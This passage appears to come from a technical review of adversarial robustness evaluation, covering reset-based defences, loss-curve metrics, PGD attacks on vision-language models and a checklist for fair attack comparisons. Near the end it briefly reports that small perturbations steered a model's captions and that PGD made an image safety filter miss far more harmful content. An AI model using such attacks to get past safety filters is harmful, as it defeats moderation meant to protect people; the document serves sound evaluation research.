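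Undefended networks are no use for ranking strong attacks, because all of them succeed almost every time. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. BIM left 0.11% accuracy, PGD 0.07%, Auto-PGD 0.10% and AutoAttack 0.01%, so the highest and lowest results differ by ten images in ten thousand.

The main experiment in the same paper gave results that should raise suspicion. Bai and colleagues inserted rows and columns of constant pixels between those of the original image, which raised clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%. All the attacks then reduced accuracy to zero. When the inserted pixels were reset to their constant value after the attack, just before classification, PGD left 88.11% accuracy, Auto-PGD 88.10% and AutoAttack 86.25%, but BIM, with 10 steps to PGD's 20, left only 60.02%.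 Across all six ways of filling the inserted pixels, BIM left 55% to 60% and AutoAttack left more than 80%.

AutoAttack should not do 26 points worse than ten steps of BIM. The attacks didn't account for the reset, so much of their perturbation went on the inserted pixels, where it was erased. BIM's successes are still valid adversarial examples, because the changes that survive the reset are within the budget. The robust accuracy of the complete system is therefore at most 60.02%, and the average of 81.87% over the five attacks is of little use as a measure of robustness. An attacker could easily account for the reset by setting the gradient to zero on the inserted pixels and running the usual loop on the rest. Bai and colleagues say that they wanted to study the shape of the loss, not to offer an unbeatable defence. Their results support the claim that the attacks exploit the inserted pixels,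 but can't show how robust the model is without those pixels.

### Loss curves as a measure of robustness

Some researchers measure the whole path of an attack as well as its outcome. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested whether such measurements can rank models. He trained a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST in three ways, using clean images, an equal mix of clean images and PGD images with ε = 0.1, or the same mix with ε = 0.2. He measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD, using α = ε/4 and three restarts.

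| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

He then recorded one path from a random start for each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The average loss after 20 steps was 0.388 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.440 for the one trained at 0.2. Durgule contrasts this small difference with a gap of almost 60 points in robust accuracy and concludes that average loss curves do not reliably rank robustness.

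The comparison takes its losses from attacks with a budget of ε = 0.1, where the models are only 2.3 points apart, but the 60-point gap appears at ε = 0.2. Durgule also recorded paths at 0.2, and comparing the average losses there would be the proper test. The data still give his conclusion some support. Among initially correct images, the attack at 0.1 succeeded on 15.2% for the first model and 10.9% for the second, so the more robust model had the higher average loss.

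The conclusion also follows from arithmetic. With two classes, the model misclassifies an image when its loss exceeds 0.69. If nine of ten images have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 5, the average loss is 0.59 and the model makes one error. If four have a loss of 0.8 and six have a loss of 0.45, the average is the same but the model makes four errors.

Gradient stability was no better a guide. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps, which is 1 if the direction stays the same. Early in the attack it averaged 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust one. The number of steps before the first misclassification separated the three models best. This isn't surprising, since the share of images never misclassified during the attack is the robust accuracy for that single run. Durgule used one dataset and one small architecture. He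 repeated the experiments with three random seeds, but the accuracy table doesn't show the spread between them.

### PGD on vision-language models

Researchers now run the same loop on models that answer questions about images. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, whose weights are public, on 500 questions from a standard test set. They used 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest. The table also gives the share of its original accuracy that each model lost.

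| ε | LLaVA accuracy | LLaVA share lost | Llama accuracy | Llama share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.4% | | 42.8% | |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 8.0% | 36.2% | 15.4% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 9.6% | 33.0% | 22.9% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 12.1% | 36.2% | 15.4% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 22.9% | 37.4% | 12.6% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 41.2% | 31.4% | 24.5% |

(Llama's clean accuracy in the last run was 41.6%.)

Fox and colleagues' comparison of Llama and LLaVA is weak evidence about the two models. They conclude that Llama was more robust, particularly at large budgets, because it lost fewer percentage points of accuracy. But Llama began with half of LLaVA's accuracy, and at the three smaller budgets in the table it lost a larger share of its starting accuracy. Llama's clean accuracy was also far below the 75.2% that its developer, Meta, reports, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own set-up.

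The attack itself fails the test with larger budgets. Llama was more accurate at 128/255 than at 8/255. A budget of 255/255 lets an attacker replace the picture with any other, yet LLaVA still got more than half of the answers right. Some questions are easy to guess without the picture, so a blank image need not reduce accuracy to zero. But an attacker who can choose any image should be able to reduce accuracy further than a blank one does, by showing the model something that suggests a wrong answer.

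Several features of the set-up may have weakened the attack or hidden its effect. The loss formula includes the image and the question but no correct answer, so the attack may not have been pushing the model towards a wrong answer. The models ran in 16-bit precision, which makes rounding errors in the gradient more likely. The scoring accepted any answer that contained a correct one or was part of one. Fox and colleagues also cite stronger results with small perturbations. Schlarmann and Hein found that changes of 1/255 were enough to control another vision-language model's captions. In another case, PGD at 8/255 raised the error rate of Meta's image safety filter on harmful content from 21% to 70%. The figures from Fox and colleagues are best read as upper limits on robustness, and probably loose ones.

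### A checklist for comparing two variants

1. Attack the same trained weights and the same initially correct images. Report the clean accuracy and the number of images.
2. Use the same norm, budget and pixel scale for both variants. Measure the largest change in the final images, after any rounding.
3. Give both the same largest movement per step. If one variant adds two signed steps of α, also run the other with steps of 2α. Otherwise, tune the step size of each with the same number of trials.
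4. Count forward and backward passes, not iterations. If one variant uses 50 dropout passes per step, let the other spend the same computation on restarts or extra steps.
5. Use the same starting points, stopping rule and rule for choosing the image to return. Save any misclassified image that the attack finds along the way.
6. Double the steps, add restarts and raise ε for both variants, and include at least one attack without gradients. A difference that disappears with more steps is a difference in speed.
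7. Include at least one adversarially trained model and report its accuracy under AutoAttack as a reference. If either variant beats AutoAttack by a wide margin, look for a fault in the test.
8. Compare perturbation sizes only on images that both variants fooled, or count failures as infinite and give the median.
9. Publish the outcome for every image. If only the first variant fools b images and only the second fools c, out of n, their success rates differ by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. For n = 9,905, b = 400 and c = 145, the difference is 2.6 points and the standard error 0.24.
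10. Repeat the comparison on several networks trained from different random seeds, and report the spread.
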